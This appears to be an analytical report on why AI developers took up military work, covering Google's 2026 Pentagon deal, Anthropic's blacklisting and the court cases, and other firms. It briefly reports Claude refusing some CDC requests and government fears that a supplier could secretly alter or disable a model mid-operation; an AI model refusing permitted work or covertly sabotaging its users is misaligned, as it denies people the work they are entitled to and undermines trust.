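Google faced much stronger political pressure in April 2026 than earlier in its return to defense work. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic the month before, and OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. If Google refused, it could expect to lose government business to them and perhaps be punished itself. The company gave a patriotic reason for the deal, with a spokesperson saying it was proud to be part of a broad consortium supporting national security, according to Geo News' *Google signs deal with Pentagon allowing use of its AI services* (2026). She didn't mention China or warn of an adversary's lead.

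### Why protest worked in 2018 but not in 2026

Hours before Google signed, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that the military could otherwise use the models in harmful ways "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). They also wanted Google to disclose its Pentagon contracts and set up an ethics board that included employees. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

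Several people then left. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, resigned in June. He later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such an agreement (Financial Express, *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*). René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android's security, also left in June, calling his decision "unavoidable" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, also of DeepMind, resigned in October. Liguori had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, and objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. As of late 2026, Google has not changed course.

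The 2026 protest involved a much smaller share of the company. The 4,000 employees who signed in 2018 were nearly 5% of a workforce of about 85,000. The 2026 letter eventually had around 1,000 signatures, according to the researcher who spoke to Nolan. Google's parent company now has more than twice as many employees as in 2018, so the share was about half a percent.

One possible reason is that employees are now more comfortable with military work. The war in Ukraine and talk of China may have persuaded some of them, and people who objected strongly may have left or never applied. But no public survey compares Google employees' views in 2018 and 2026, and the number of signatures is a poor substitute. The researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal or the letter, because Google had never clearly announced that it was negotiating. In 2024, 5% of DeepMind's staff supported that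 year's letter, about the same share as had supported the Maven petition across the company, so opinion may have changed less among the people who build the models than in the rest of Google.

Employees also have less bargaining power than in 2018, when technology companies were competing hard for engineers and a few resignations by specialists could delay a project. Since then, Google and its competitors have made large layoffs, and managers hope that AI will do some of the engineers' work. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that this had weakened workers' influence. That loss of influence can't explain why Google decided to return to defense work, because the company was pursuing the Pentagon's cloud contract in 2021, when engineers were still in great demand. It better explains why later protests failed to stop work Google had already started.

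Google has also made protest harder to organize. The same former employee said that after Maven the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The 2024 dismissals showed that employees could lose their jobs over a sit-in. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues were "scared of retaliation", while Google says it has strict policies against retaliation and dedicated channels for raising concerns. DeepMind's staff still signed their letter a month after the dismissals.

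The structure of the contracts probably mattered at least as much. Maven was a single project with an end date, and Google's own engineers were doing the work. Employees could demand that the company let the contract expire, and those assigned to it could refuse to help. The 2026 deal amended an existing agreement and gave the Pentagon access to a model that thousands of people had built for general use. An engineer who improves Gemini's ability to read long documents improves it for both military and civilian users, so she has no separate military task to refuse. On a classified network, she also can't find out what the military does with her work.

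Google also had more to lose by refusing in 2026 than in 2018. When it left Maven, it gave up one contract and suffered no official punishment. By 2026, it had a much larger government business to protect, and Anthropic's case had shown how a refusal could hurt a company. Google's employees had less power than before to make it refuse.

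## The 2026 break between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic refused a term similar to one Google accepted two months later, which let the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Anthropic had worked on classified networks for longer than its rivals and had warned more than most about AI's risks. Its dispute with the government shows how a safety-minded developer behaved when its limits on how its models could be used conflicted with its defense business.

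### From a contract negotiation to a ban

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", according to the undisputed facts in the August 2026 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Months after making this demand of Anthropic, the Pentagon made it general policy.

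From December, Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Amodei argued, as he also did in public, that the two limits were needed because existing law was not written for AI surveillance and Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. On 15 January he wrote that his proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and that he was not questioning the department's expertise in running operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

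Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had meanwhile made the demand a rule. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services. This left Michael less room to compromise, because exempting Anthropic would now have broken the rule.

In February, Axios reported that the military had used Claude in the American intervention in Venezuela. The Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The California ruling doesn't name the operation, though Venezuela would fit the timing. It also doesn't establish whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or that the operation was moral or legal. Before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic,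 Amodei told it that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

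Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

President Trump responded at 3:47 p.m. the next day, apparently more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

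Civilian agencies began to comply within hours. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), whose specialists had tested Claude for nuclear knowledge, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. The ruling does not specify whether those safety tests were part of the paused work.

Anthropic received the formal designations on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In September, the department said it had stopped using them, including in Maven, although the National Security Agency reportedly had permission to keep an advanced Anthropic model.

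### OpenAI's agreement of the same day

OpenAI announced its agreement for the Pentagon's classified network on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon had said it would cut ties with Anthropic. The part of the contract that OpenAI published allowed use for "all lawful purposes". But OpenAI said the agreement still protected against mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models in autonomous weapons. It also said the agreement was safer than Anthropic's had been.

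OpenAI's criticism of labs that rely mainly on usage policies was fair in Anthropic's case, because Anthropic's limits on military users were only contractual. OpenAI claimed "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms, so it could presumably build limits into the system as well.

Critics doubted that OpenAI's limits meant much. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in the deal was "safety theater" and that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about it was "just straight up lies". He wrote this on the day OpenAI, a competitor, took over Anthropic's customer. Charlie Bullock of LawAI was less harsh but couldn't rule out that unpublished parts of the contract undermined OpenAI's limits.

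The published parts of OpenAI's contract don't settle whether its limits went further than existing law. If they only repeated the law, OpenAI accepted roughly what Anthropic had refused. If they went further, the Pentagon allowed OpenAI the kind of restriction it had just called intolerable, and its dispute with Anthropic was at least partly about something else. Amodei thought it was, and wrote in the same memo that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic for not supporting Trump and for supporting AI regulation, as well as for keeping its limits.

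### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument was about who has the authority to decide how the military fights. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". On this view, the law already limits what the military may do, and a supplier that adds its own limits takes power that voters did not give it. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the same argument in April, writing that the military needs full access to any Anthropic model it builds into sensitive systems, as MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports.

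Michael gave more specific reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March, which the government later used to justify the designation. He described a risk that had grown in stages:

1. Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the Pentagon more than the law does.
2. It asked for a role in approving operations.
3. It used the negotiations for publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press.
4. Its leaders questioned the use of Claude in an operation that the existing contract clearly allowed, at a time when American forces were in action.

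His claim about approving operations came from a meeting on 4 December. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer defending a ship against missiles would hardly have time to call and wait for an answer.

Michael also argued that the Pentagon has to trust whoever supplies an AI model, because nobody can fully inspect how the model works. A supplier that disapproved of an operation might disable the model or secretly change its behavior. The government noted that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Soldiers could die if a model refused in the same way during a battle.

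The government also gave a reason why it didn't just stop buying Claude. The model reached the Pentagon inside other companies' products, and government lawyers argued that ordinary purchasing powers would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor.

These are serious reasons to choose another supplier. Even Lawfare, a legal publication that found "serious legal problems" with the government's actions, accepted that Claude's reliability raised some worrying questions from the government's point of view. But these concerns are weaker reasons to designate Anthropic a security threat. Hegseth had threatened three days earlier to declare the company essential to national defense, and his department kept using Claude for months after the designation.

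The argument from authority also depends on the law effectively limiting how the military uses AI. Many of the restrictions are rules the executive branch sets for itself, so a developer that agrees to "any lawful use" also agrees to uses that become lawful later. Trump canceled one set of these rules in June 2026, when he rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance.

### Two laws, two courts

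Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In the California court, it challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defense procurement law. The other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under that act has 60 days to take its case directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

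The laws define supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She read Section 3252 as a law against covert attacks. Anthropic had openly refused a contract term, and she saw no reason to believe it would secretly sabotage its own model. She wrote that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms.

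Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. The law required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures, and nothing in the record showed that he had. Pentagon rules required the under secretary responsible for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation it was supposed to justify. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

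The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April, it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case (No. 26-1049). The judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against the danger of interfering with how the military obtains AI during the war with Iran.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate", according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates the design and operation of its product when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that the supplier's motive doesn't matter.

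The majority accepted Lin's reading that Section 3252 requires a bad motive, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) points out. It also did not reject her finding that Anthropic had none, but it held that the 2018 act requires no such motive.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the act to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes both opinions.

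Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently and partly because the judges drew different conclusions from much the same events.

| Event | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses "all lawful uses" | An open position in a negotiation, which is not sabotage | A refusal of an essential term, for which the Pentagon may exclude a supplier |
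| Claude refuses requests from a civilian agency | The CDC was using the commercial version, and Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem | Evidence that trained-in limits can block government work |
| Anthropic questions a military operation | One executive made a comment, and the company took no action | A dispute that left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform |
| Anthropic criticizes the Pentagon in public | Protected speech and a major reason for the punishment | Protected speech, but not the reason for the exclusion |

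They also assessed Anthropic's technical power differently. Michael told the California court on 17 March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic replied that it can't access a model once the model is on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon and cloud providers test every new version before use. A week later, Michael wrote only about the danger from updates. Katsas reasoned that a company "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training" could deliver a model with limits already built in, which wouldn't require an off switch. Testing should catch many such limits, though perhaps not one that appears only in rare battlefield conditions.

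The courts disagreed most sharply over free speech. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. Hegseth and Trump had attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance", and the threat of designation came only after the dispute became public. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term. The timing supports that view, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and the government acted against it only after the refusal. But government lawyers weakened this explanation in California by arguing that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this to mean that accepting the terms would not have protected the company.

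The two courts also reviewed actions of different scope. Lin's case included Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which were much harder to justify on security grounds than keeping Claude out of Pentagon systems.

### Where the case stands

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and contract work but leave civilian agencies free to use it. The practical effect is still partly uncertain. Steptoe reported in October that the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it must do to apply the ban broadly.

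On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the law's protections, and that the majority had ignored evidence of retaliation and departed from the court's own precedents on fair procedure. According to Foretek, the government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance. The court had not announced a decision by then.

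Anthropic had far more outside support in court than the government did. Former military secretaries, technology trade groups and investors filed briefs on its side, as the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed one in their personal capacity, even though OpenAI had just replaced Anthropic and Google would soon sign its own classified deal. The only outside brief for the government came from the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank.

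If the September ruling stands, it could affect other developers, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safety mechanisms, which sounds much like the power that worried Katsas, so the Pentagon could in principle use the same law against OpenAI after a disagreement. That may not matter while the two are on good terms, but the risk gives every supplier a reason to avoid a public quarrel with the Pentagon.

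### Did fear of AI draw Anthropic in or hold it back?

Anthropic acted as one would expect if fear of the technology had shaped its defense work. It refused uses it thought dangerous, despite the threat of a penalty, and went on helping with safety. Three days before his deadline, Hegseth told the company what the penalty would be, so it knew the risk when it refused, though it may have doubted that he would carry out so drastic a threat. A few weeks after the break, it briefed senior officials on Claude Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities, before letting anyone outside the company use it. It later gave government partners access and helped to secure critical software at no charge to national security customers.

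The two limits that Anthropic defended rested on Claude's unreliability and on civil liberties. Neither depended on fears of catastrophe, such as AI escaping human control or helping terrorists build a biological weapon. An ordinary engineering company might also refuse to supply a product for combat if it had never tested it for that use.

The limits also allowed most military work. In June 2026, Bloomberg asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International said had killed 156 people. He said Anthropic didn't know whether Claude was involved, but such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines. Fear of AI evidently did not lead Anthropic to rule out work on lethal operations in which people make the final decision.

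The dispute shows that by late 2025 Anthropic wanted to keep its defense work, though it reveals less about why the company took up that work in 2024. Anthropic negotiated for three months and gave up most of its restrictions. A developer that needed the security agencies only to check its models for dangerous knowledge could have kept the testing and given up the military business. Something else must have made supplying the Pentagon attractive, perhaps Amodei's belief that democracies need the best AI, the prospect of future sales, or influence over how the military uses AI.

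Anthropic's concern about catastrophe may also have given it practical reasons to refuse. The company told the court that dropping its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Many of its employees presumably joined because of that purpose, and losing them could have hurt the company more than losing the Pentagon as a customer.

The other developers' behavior suggests that belief in catastrophic risk was not enough to make a developer refuse. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the same 2023 statement on extinction risk as Amodei, but both companies accepted lawful-use terms in 2026 and were among the eight suppliers that the Pentagon announced in May for its classified networks. The case is therefore good evidence that concern about AI limited one developer's defense work, but much weaker evidence that it drew developers into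 such work.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Another possibility is that developers gave the government its argument for taking control. They have said that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. The argument is that no government would let a private company decide how it uses its nuclear weapons, so none should let Anthropic decide how it uses Claude.

Anthropic had supplied material for this argument, most directly when it asked the White House in 2025 to treat powerful AI as "a critical national asset". In November, the America First Policy Institute used the company's own warnings against it.

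The reasoning has some force, because a company that says its product could change the balance of world power can't easily expect to set the terms of its use like any other software company. But the comparison to nuclear weapons supports public control more clearly than it supports "any lawful use". Governments surround nuclear weapons with special safeguards because ordinary military rules aren't enough. By the same logic, military AI would need stricter limits, though it might be better to set them in legislation than in a company's contract.

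There is little sign that the comparison moved the government. Trump and Hegseth relied on the authority of the commander-in-chief, which would apply equally to a supplier of radios or satellites. Michael wrote about contract terms, publicity and the risk of hidden changes. Even the think tank's main argument in the D.C. Circuit didn't depend on AI being catastrophic. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage.

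The penalty doesn't fit the comparison to a bomb either. By excluding Claude, the Pentagon left the model in private hands and gave up its own access. A government that saw Claude that way would have tried to take control of it. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act came closer to that, but the administration had apparently dropped it by 27 February. The export controls that the Commerce Department briefly imposed in June fit the comparison better, but they came three months after the break.

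AI researchers' less dramatic warning that nobody can fully predict what these models will do did help the government. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Amodei had used a similar concern to argue that Claude should not control weapons by itself, but the judges took it as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude a supplier it didn't trust.

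Anthropic's safeguards may also have helped the government argue that Claude might fail when the military needed it. Some of the government's best evidence was that Claude had refused requests at the CDC. The public record doesn't describe those requests, but researchers at a disease agency are likely to ask about dangerous pathogens, and Anthropic trains its commercial models to be careful with such questions because the answers could help someone make a biological weapon.

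## Developers with other messages, in the United States and abroad

If fear of AI had been necessary to bring developers into defense work, companies without that fear should have stayed out or come in later. Meta's leaders played down the danger, and Mistral and Cohere, two developers based outside the United States, sold their models with different arguments. Elon Musk's xAI bears on the related question of whether a founder who warns of catastrophe keeps limits on military customers.

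### Meta and xAI

In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea of AI taking over the world ridiculous. Neither he nor Mark Zuckerberg signed that year's statement on extinction risk. Meta still made Llama available to American defense agencies in November 2024, ten months after OpenAI deleted its ban on military use and about five months after Anthropic made exceptions to its usage policy for some government agencies.

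In May 2025, Meta announced a partnership with Anduril to build mixed-reality headsets for soldiers, which display information over the wearer's view. The companies planned to connect the headsets to Anduril's Lattice software so that a soldier could direct drones and see what distant sensors had detected. Zuckerberg said he was proud to help bring the technology to American service members. Meta had by then lost tens of billions of dollars developing headsets and related products for consumers, so it had a commercial reason to want a military buyer. There is no public sign that the Pentagon asked Meta to give up a limit on military use.

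Musk had warned about AI for about a decade, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*, Hogg (2024) named him and Sam Altman as leaders warning about machines smarter than people. Yet his company xAI signed its Pentagon agreement in July 2025, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had entered defense work, partly because he only launched it in 2023. He also had little need for a new argument for defense work, because his rocket company, SpaceX, had been launching military satellites for years.

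There is no public record of xAI defending a limit on military use. In February 2026, a senior official told Axios that xAI, OpenAI and Google had agreed to drop, for their Pentagon work, the guardrails that apply to ordinary users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026). The government was then in a dispute with Anthropic, so the official had reason to make the other companies sound cooperative. But xAI did accept lawful-use terms, and Musk's warnings evidently didn't lead it to act as Anthropic did.

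### Mistral and European independence

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is Europe's best-known developer of large language models. In April 2024, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said other executives had a "very religious" fascination with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities in every field. He said he was an atheist and didn't believe in AGI.

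On 10 February 2025, Mistral announced a partnership with the German defense company Helsing, whose strike drones were already in use in Ukraine. Helsing (2025) said the two would develop vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and plain-language instructions and produce actions for a machine to carry out. An operator might tell a drone what to look for, and the drone could report what it saw and move accordingly. The partnership was closer to combat than most of what American developers had announced by then, though OpenAI's drone-defense project with Anduril was comparable.

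Mensch gave Europe's technological leadership and "strategic advantage" as his reasons. He did not mention any danger from AI itself.

Within a month, on 4 March 2025, France's defense AI agency, AMIAD, signed a protocol with Mistral. It covers finished products for French forces as well as research on subjects such as robotics and models small enough to run aboard equipment. The Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025) gives the purpose as French leadership and technological sovereignty in defense.

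A larger agreement came in December 2025. It lets the armed forces and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service use Mistral's models and software, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). It runs for three years, and the ministry has not disclosed its value. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* predicts that early uses will be mostly staff work, such as translating manuals and searching maintenance records, but this is an inference from Mistral's product range.

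The "sovereignty" framing resembles the rivalry framing, but the danger is dependence on a foreign supplier, often an American one. Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry that Anthropic's Mythos should not scan the army's code, because France would then find it nearly impossible to end the dependence (The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*). He has also used the rivalry argument. When Pope Leo called for the disarmament of AI in May 2026, Mensch replied that Europe has threatening adversaries and so needs "our own capabilities", according to The Next Web's *Mistral's Arthur Mensch directly rebuts Pope Leo on AI in warfare*.

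The sovereignty argument became much more popular after Mistral's first defense deal. Chatham House traces the change in European opinion to a series of events starting in February 2025, when the Trump administration threatened to cut Ukraine's access to Starlink. Disputes over Greenland and tariffs followed. By March 2026, 86% of Europeans in one poll thought it plausible that Washington would suddenly restrict their access to critical technology. Mistral had partnered with Helsing before most of this happened.

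Mensch leaves decisions about military use to the customer. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he said in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used by defence* (2026). He argued that a defense ministry has far more legitimacy to decide than a technology supplier. Pete Hegseth told Anthropic something similar. Mensch accepted responsibility only for choosing whom to work with. Boursorama's *IA et défense* (2026), a French account of the same interview, adds that Mistral deploys small models that can go into weapons systems such as drones to make them more autonomous.

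Defense brings in 10 to 15% of Mistral's revenue, while Anthropic said all its government contracts bring in under 1% of its own. The commercial explanation for defense work is therefore considerably stronger for Mistral. Mistral's military customers also include Luxembourg and Singapore, and European independence doesn't explain selling to Singapore.

The French state is a customer of Mistral and also an indirect shareholder through the public investment bank Bpifrance, as KultureGeek's *La France renforce son accord avec Mistral pour l'IA dans les ministères* notes. But France failed to get European money for Arcadia, a military command project involving Mistral, Thales and Safran, apparently because the project seemed too French, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026).

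Mensch changed his mind about AGI but still dismissed the danger. In May 2026, Mistral said it was now working toward AGI, and Mensch told AFP that the idea of such a system running amok made "absolutely no sense" because Mistral always deploys its models where people can unplug them. In September, he called the American debate about AI safety a cover for his rivals' "negligence" (Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*).

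### Cohere and the Canadian market

Cohere, a Toronto company founded in 2019, sells language models mainly to businesses. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told The Guardian shortly before the British government's 2023 AI safety summit that doomsday warnings distracted from more immediate problems.

Cohere was doing security work by October 2024. According to a government memo dated October 1 and obtained by The Logic, Canada's signals-intelligence agency already had a contract for Cohere's technology. The memo was a briefing for Prime Minister Justin Trudeau before he met Gomez. The contract's value and the agency's uses for the models are not public.

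Cohere also looked for American customers. In March 2025, Dave Ferris, its head of public-sector business, testified to a US Senate armed services subcommittee (Ferris 2025, *Written Testimony of Dave Ferris*). Ferris, a former Canadian officer, had worked at the Pentagon. BetaKit's *Cohere announces partnership with Thales Canada amid defence tech push* reports that Cohere had a partnership with Second Front Systems, which supplies software to the Pentagon.

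Most of its later defense deals, however, came through contractors who wanted to sell to Canada:

- In December 2025, Thales agreed to use Cohere's AI in servicing Canadian naval ships. The Logic (2025) reports that the deal helps Thales meet obligations to the Canadian government, which expects its defense suppliers to bring business to Canadian firms.
- In March 2026, Saab and Cohere agreed to explore putting its models into the GlobalEye surveillance aircraft. Saab was trying to sell GlobalEye to Canada and called the agreement "directly connected" to that opportunity, according to BetaKit's *Cohere teams up with Swedish defence firm Saab on AI for surveillance*.
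- Cohere also worked with both companies competing to build Canada's next submarines, so it could have a part in the project whichever one won.

Government demand explains this pattern well. A foreign contractor that needs to please the Canadian government has a reason to hire a Canadian AI company, whatever the AI company's views on China or human extinction.

By 2026 Cohere was presenting its work as "sovereign" AI. In May, it agreed with Calian (2026), a Canadian defense supplier, to test Cohere's software for mission planning and decision support. Ferris spoke of AI that defense teams could trust, and the two companies did not announce any forbidden uses. In October, the Canadian government committed up to $1.6 billion to buy a stake in Cohere. *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) describes this as a commercial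 investment alongside private companies. Canada's trade dispute with the United States had made independence from American suppliers more attractive, but the dispute began after Cohere's first known intelligence contract.

### Chinese developers and civil–military fusion

Under its policy of "civil–military fusion," China expects private companies to help modernize the armed forces. Phenomenal World describes the policy as an attempt to remove the barriers between civilian technology and defense production. A Chinese developer therefore has less freedom to refuse defense work than an American one, and its cooperation is weaker evidence of its beliefs.

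The best-known case is DeepSeek, which makes some of the most widely used Chinese models. According to Chatham House, the Chinese military has based some of its experiments with autonomous drones on DeepSeek's models and is integrating the models more widely. That doesn't establish that DeepSeek sold or gave the military anything, because anyone can download its models without asking, as with Llama.

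In June 2025, an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations. Earlier that year, the US Commerce Department put another developer, Zhipu, on a trade blacklist for allegedly helping to modernize the Chinese military. Zhipu said this had no factual basis. Both allegations come from a rival government that uses them to justify export controls. Chatham House writes that Washington tends to see almost all Chinese technology as potentially military because the Chinese state can call on any company. An accusation based on that assumption would apply even to a developer with no military customers.

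Without a reliable date of entry or statement of motives, DeepSeek can't count for or against any of the explanations.

### Comparing the developers

The table lists the developers in order of entry and follows four coding rules:

- **Entry** is the earliest public evidence that a company supplied a military or intelligence agency, or deliberately opened its models to one.
- **Catastrophic-risk language** is strong if the founder or chief executive had by then signed a public warning that AI could endanger humanity. It is weak if the company's leaders had dismissed such warnings or seldom raised them.
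- **Rivalry or sovereignty language** is strong if the company used it to justify its first defense work. It is moderate if its leaders had only argued in general terms that their country should lead in AI, and weak if there is little on record.
- **Limits** count as tested only if a government is known to have pressed the company to drop them.

| Developer | Catastrophic-risk language before entry | Rivalry or sovereignty language by entry | Entry | Limits kept under pressure |
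|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Weak | Weak | 2017, with Project Maven | In 2026, wording against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but no veto |
| OpenAI | Strong | Moderate | January 2024 | Claims limits on the same two uses, but accepted "all lawful purposes" |
| Anthropic | Strong | Moderate | June 2024 | Refused the same two uses and lost its Pentagon business |
| Cohere | Weak | Weak | By October 2024 | Not tested |
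| Meta | Weak | Strong | November 2024 | Not tested |
| Mistral | Weak | Strong | February 2025 | Not tested; leaves uses to the customer |
| xAI | Strong | Weak | July 2025 | None known |
| DeepSeek | Not coded | Not coded | Unknown | Unknown |

Some of these codes are debatable. Google left Maven and later came back through its cloud business. Dating its entry to that return, in the early 2020s, wouldn't change its codes, but dating it to the prototype agreement of July 2025 would make both strong, because by then Demis Hassabis had signed the extinction statement and Google had published its argument about democracies. Cohere's sovereignty language is coded "weak" partly because little is known about its first contract. Anthropic, which its founders built around concern about AI, is very different from xAI, but both are coded "strong."

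### What the comparison weakens

Google, Cohere, Meta and Mistral took up military or intelligence work without warning much about catastrophe, so developers didn't need to believe in catastrophic risk to do such work. This is the firmest result in the table because it draws on four companies in three countries and doesn't depend on exact dates.

The timing gives only weak support to the milder claim that the fear made companies enter defense work sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic moved before Cohere, Meta and Mistral, but if xAI is added to the first group, the average gap between the groups is only about three months. That gap would disappear if Cohere's intelligence contract began eight or nine months before the memo that mentions it. Mistral also formed its first defense partnership less than two years after its founding, compared with about three years for Anthropic and more than eight for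 OpenAI. Leaving Google out of the average makes the claim look stronger, since Google entered years before the others.

Rivalry doesn't seem to have been a necessary condition either, at least as a public argument. Google joined Maven without making that argument, and xAI seems to have said little about rivalry before its Pentagon agreement. A wish to please Trump can't be the general cause, because a French and a Canadian company had little reason to share it. His threats may have helped both companies by giving their governments a reason to buy from domestic suppliers. The war in Ukraine seems to have mattered more for Mistral than for the American developers, since Mistral's first defense partner was already making drones for that war.

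Only one company is known to have accepted a heavy loss to keep its limits on military use, and it had warned of catastrophe. This hints at a link between such warnings and keeping limits, but nobody is known to have pressed Meta, Mistral or Cohere in the same way, and xAI had also warned of catastrophe but had no such limits.

### What it cannot separate

There are only seven usable cases, and they aren't independent. Six of the companies entered defense work within about eighteen months of each other, and executives at each could see what the others were doing. Fear of AI might have led Anthropic to enter, and Anthropic's head start might then have worried competitors who didn't share that fear. If so, the catastrophic-risk framing would have affected the industry even though most companies didn't use it. Meta's move is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with a simple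 wish for government support.

Outside the United States, sovereignty, government demand and revenue are almost impossible to separate. The French ministry wants Mistral because it is French, Mistral advertises that it is French, and the state provides part of the money that keeps it French. Chatham House expects governments to pay a "sovereignty premium" for products that are less advanced but politically safer, which would make the sovereignty argument a direct source of income. Mensch can fully believe that argument even if it is also his best sales pitch.

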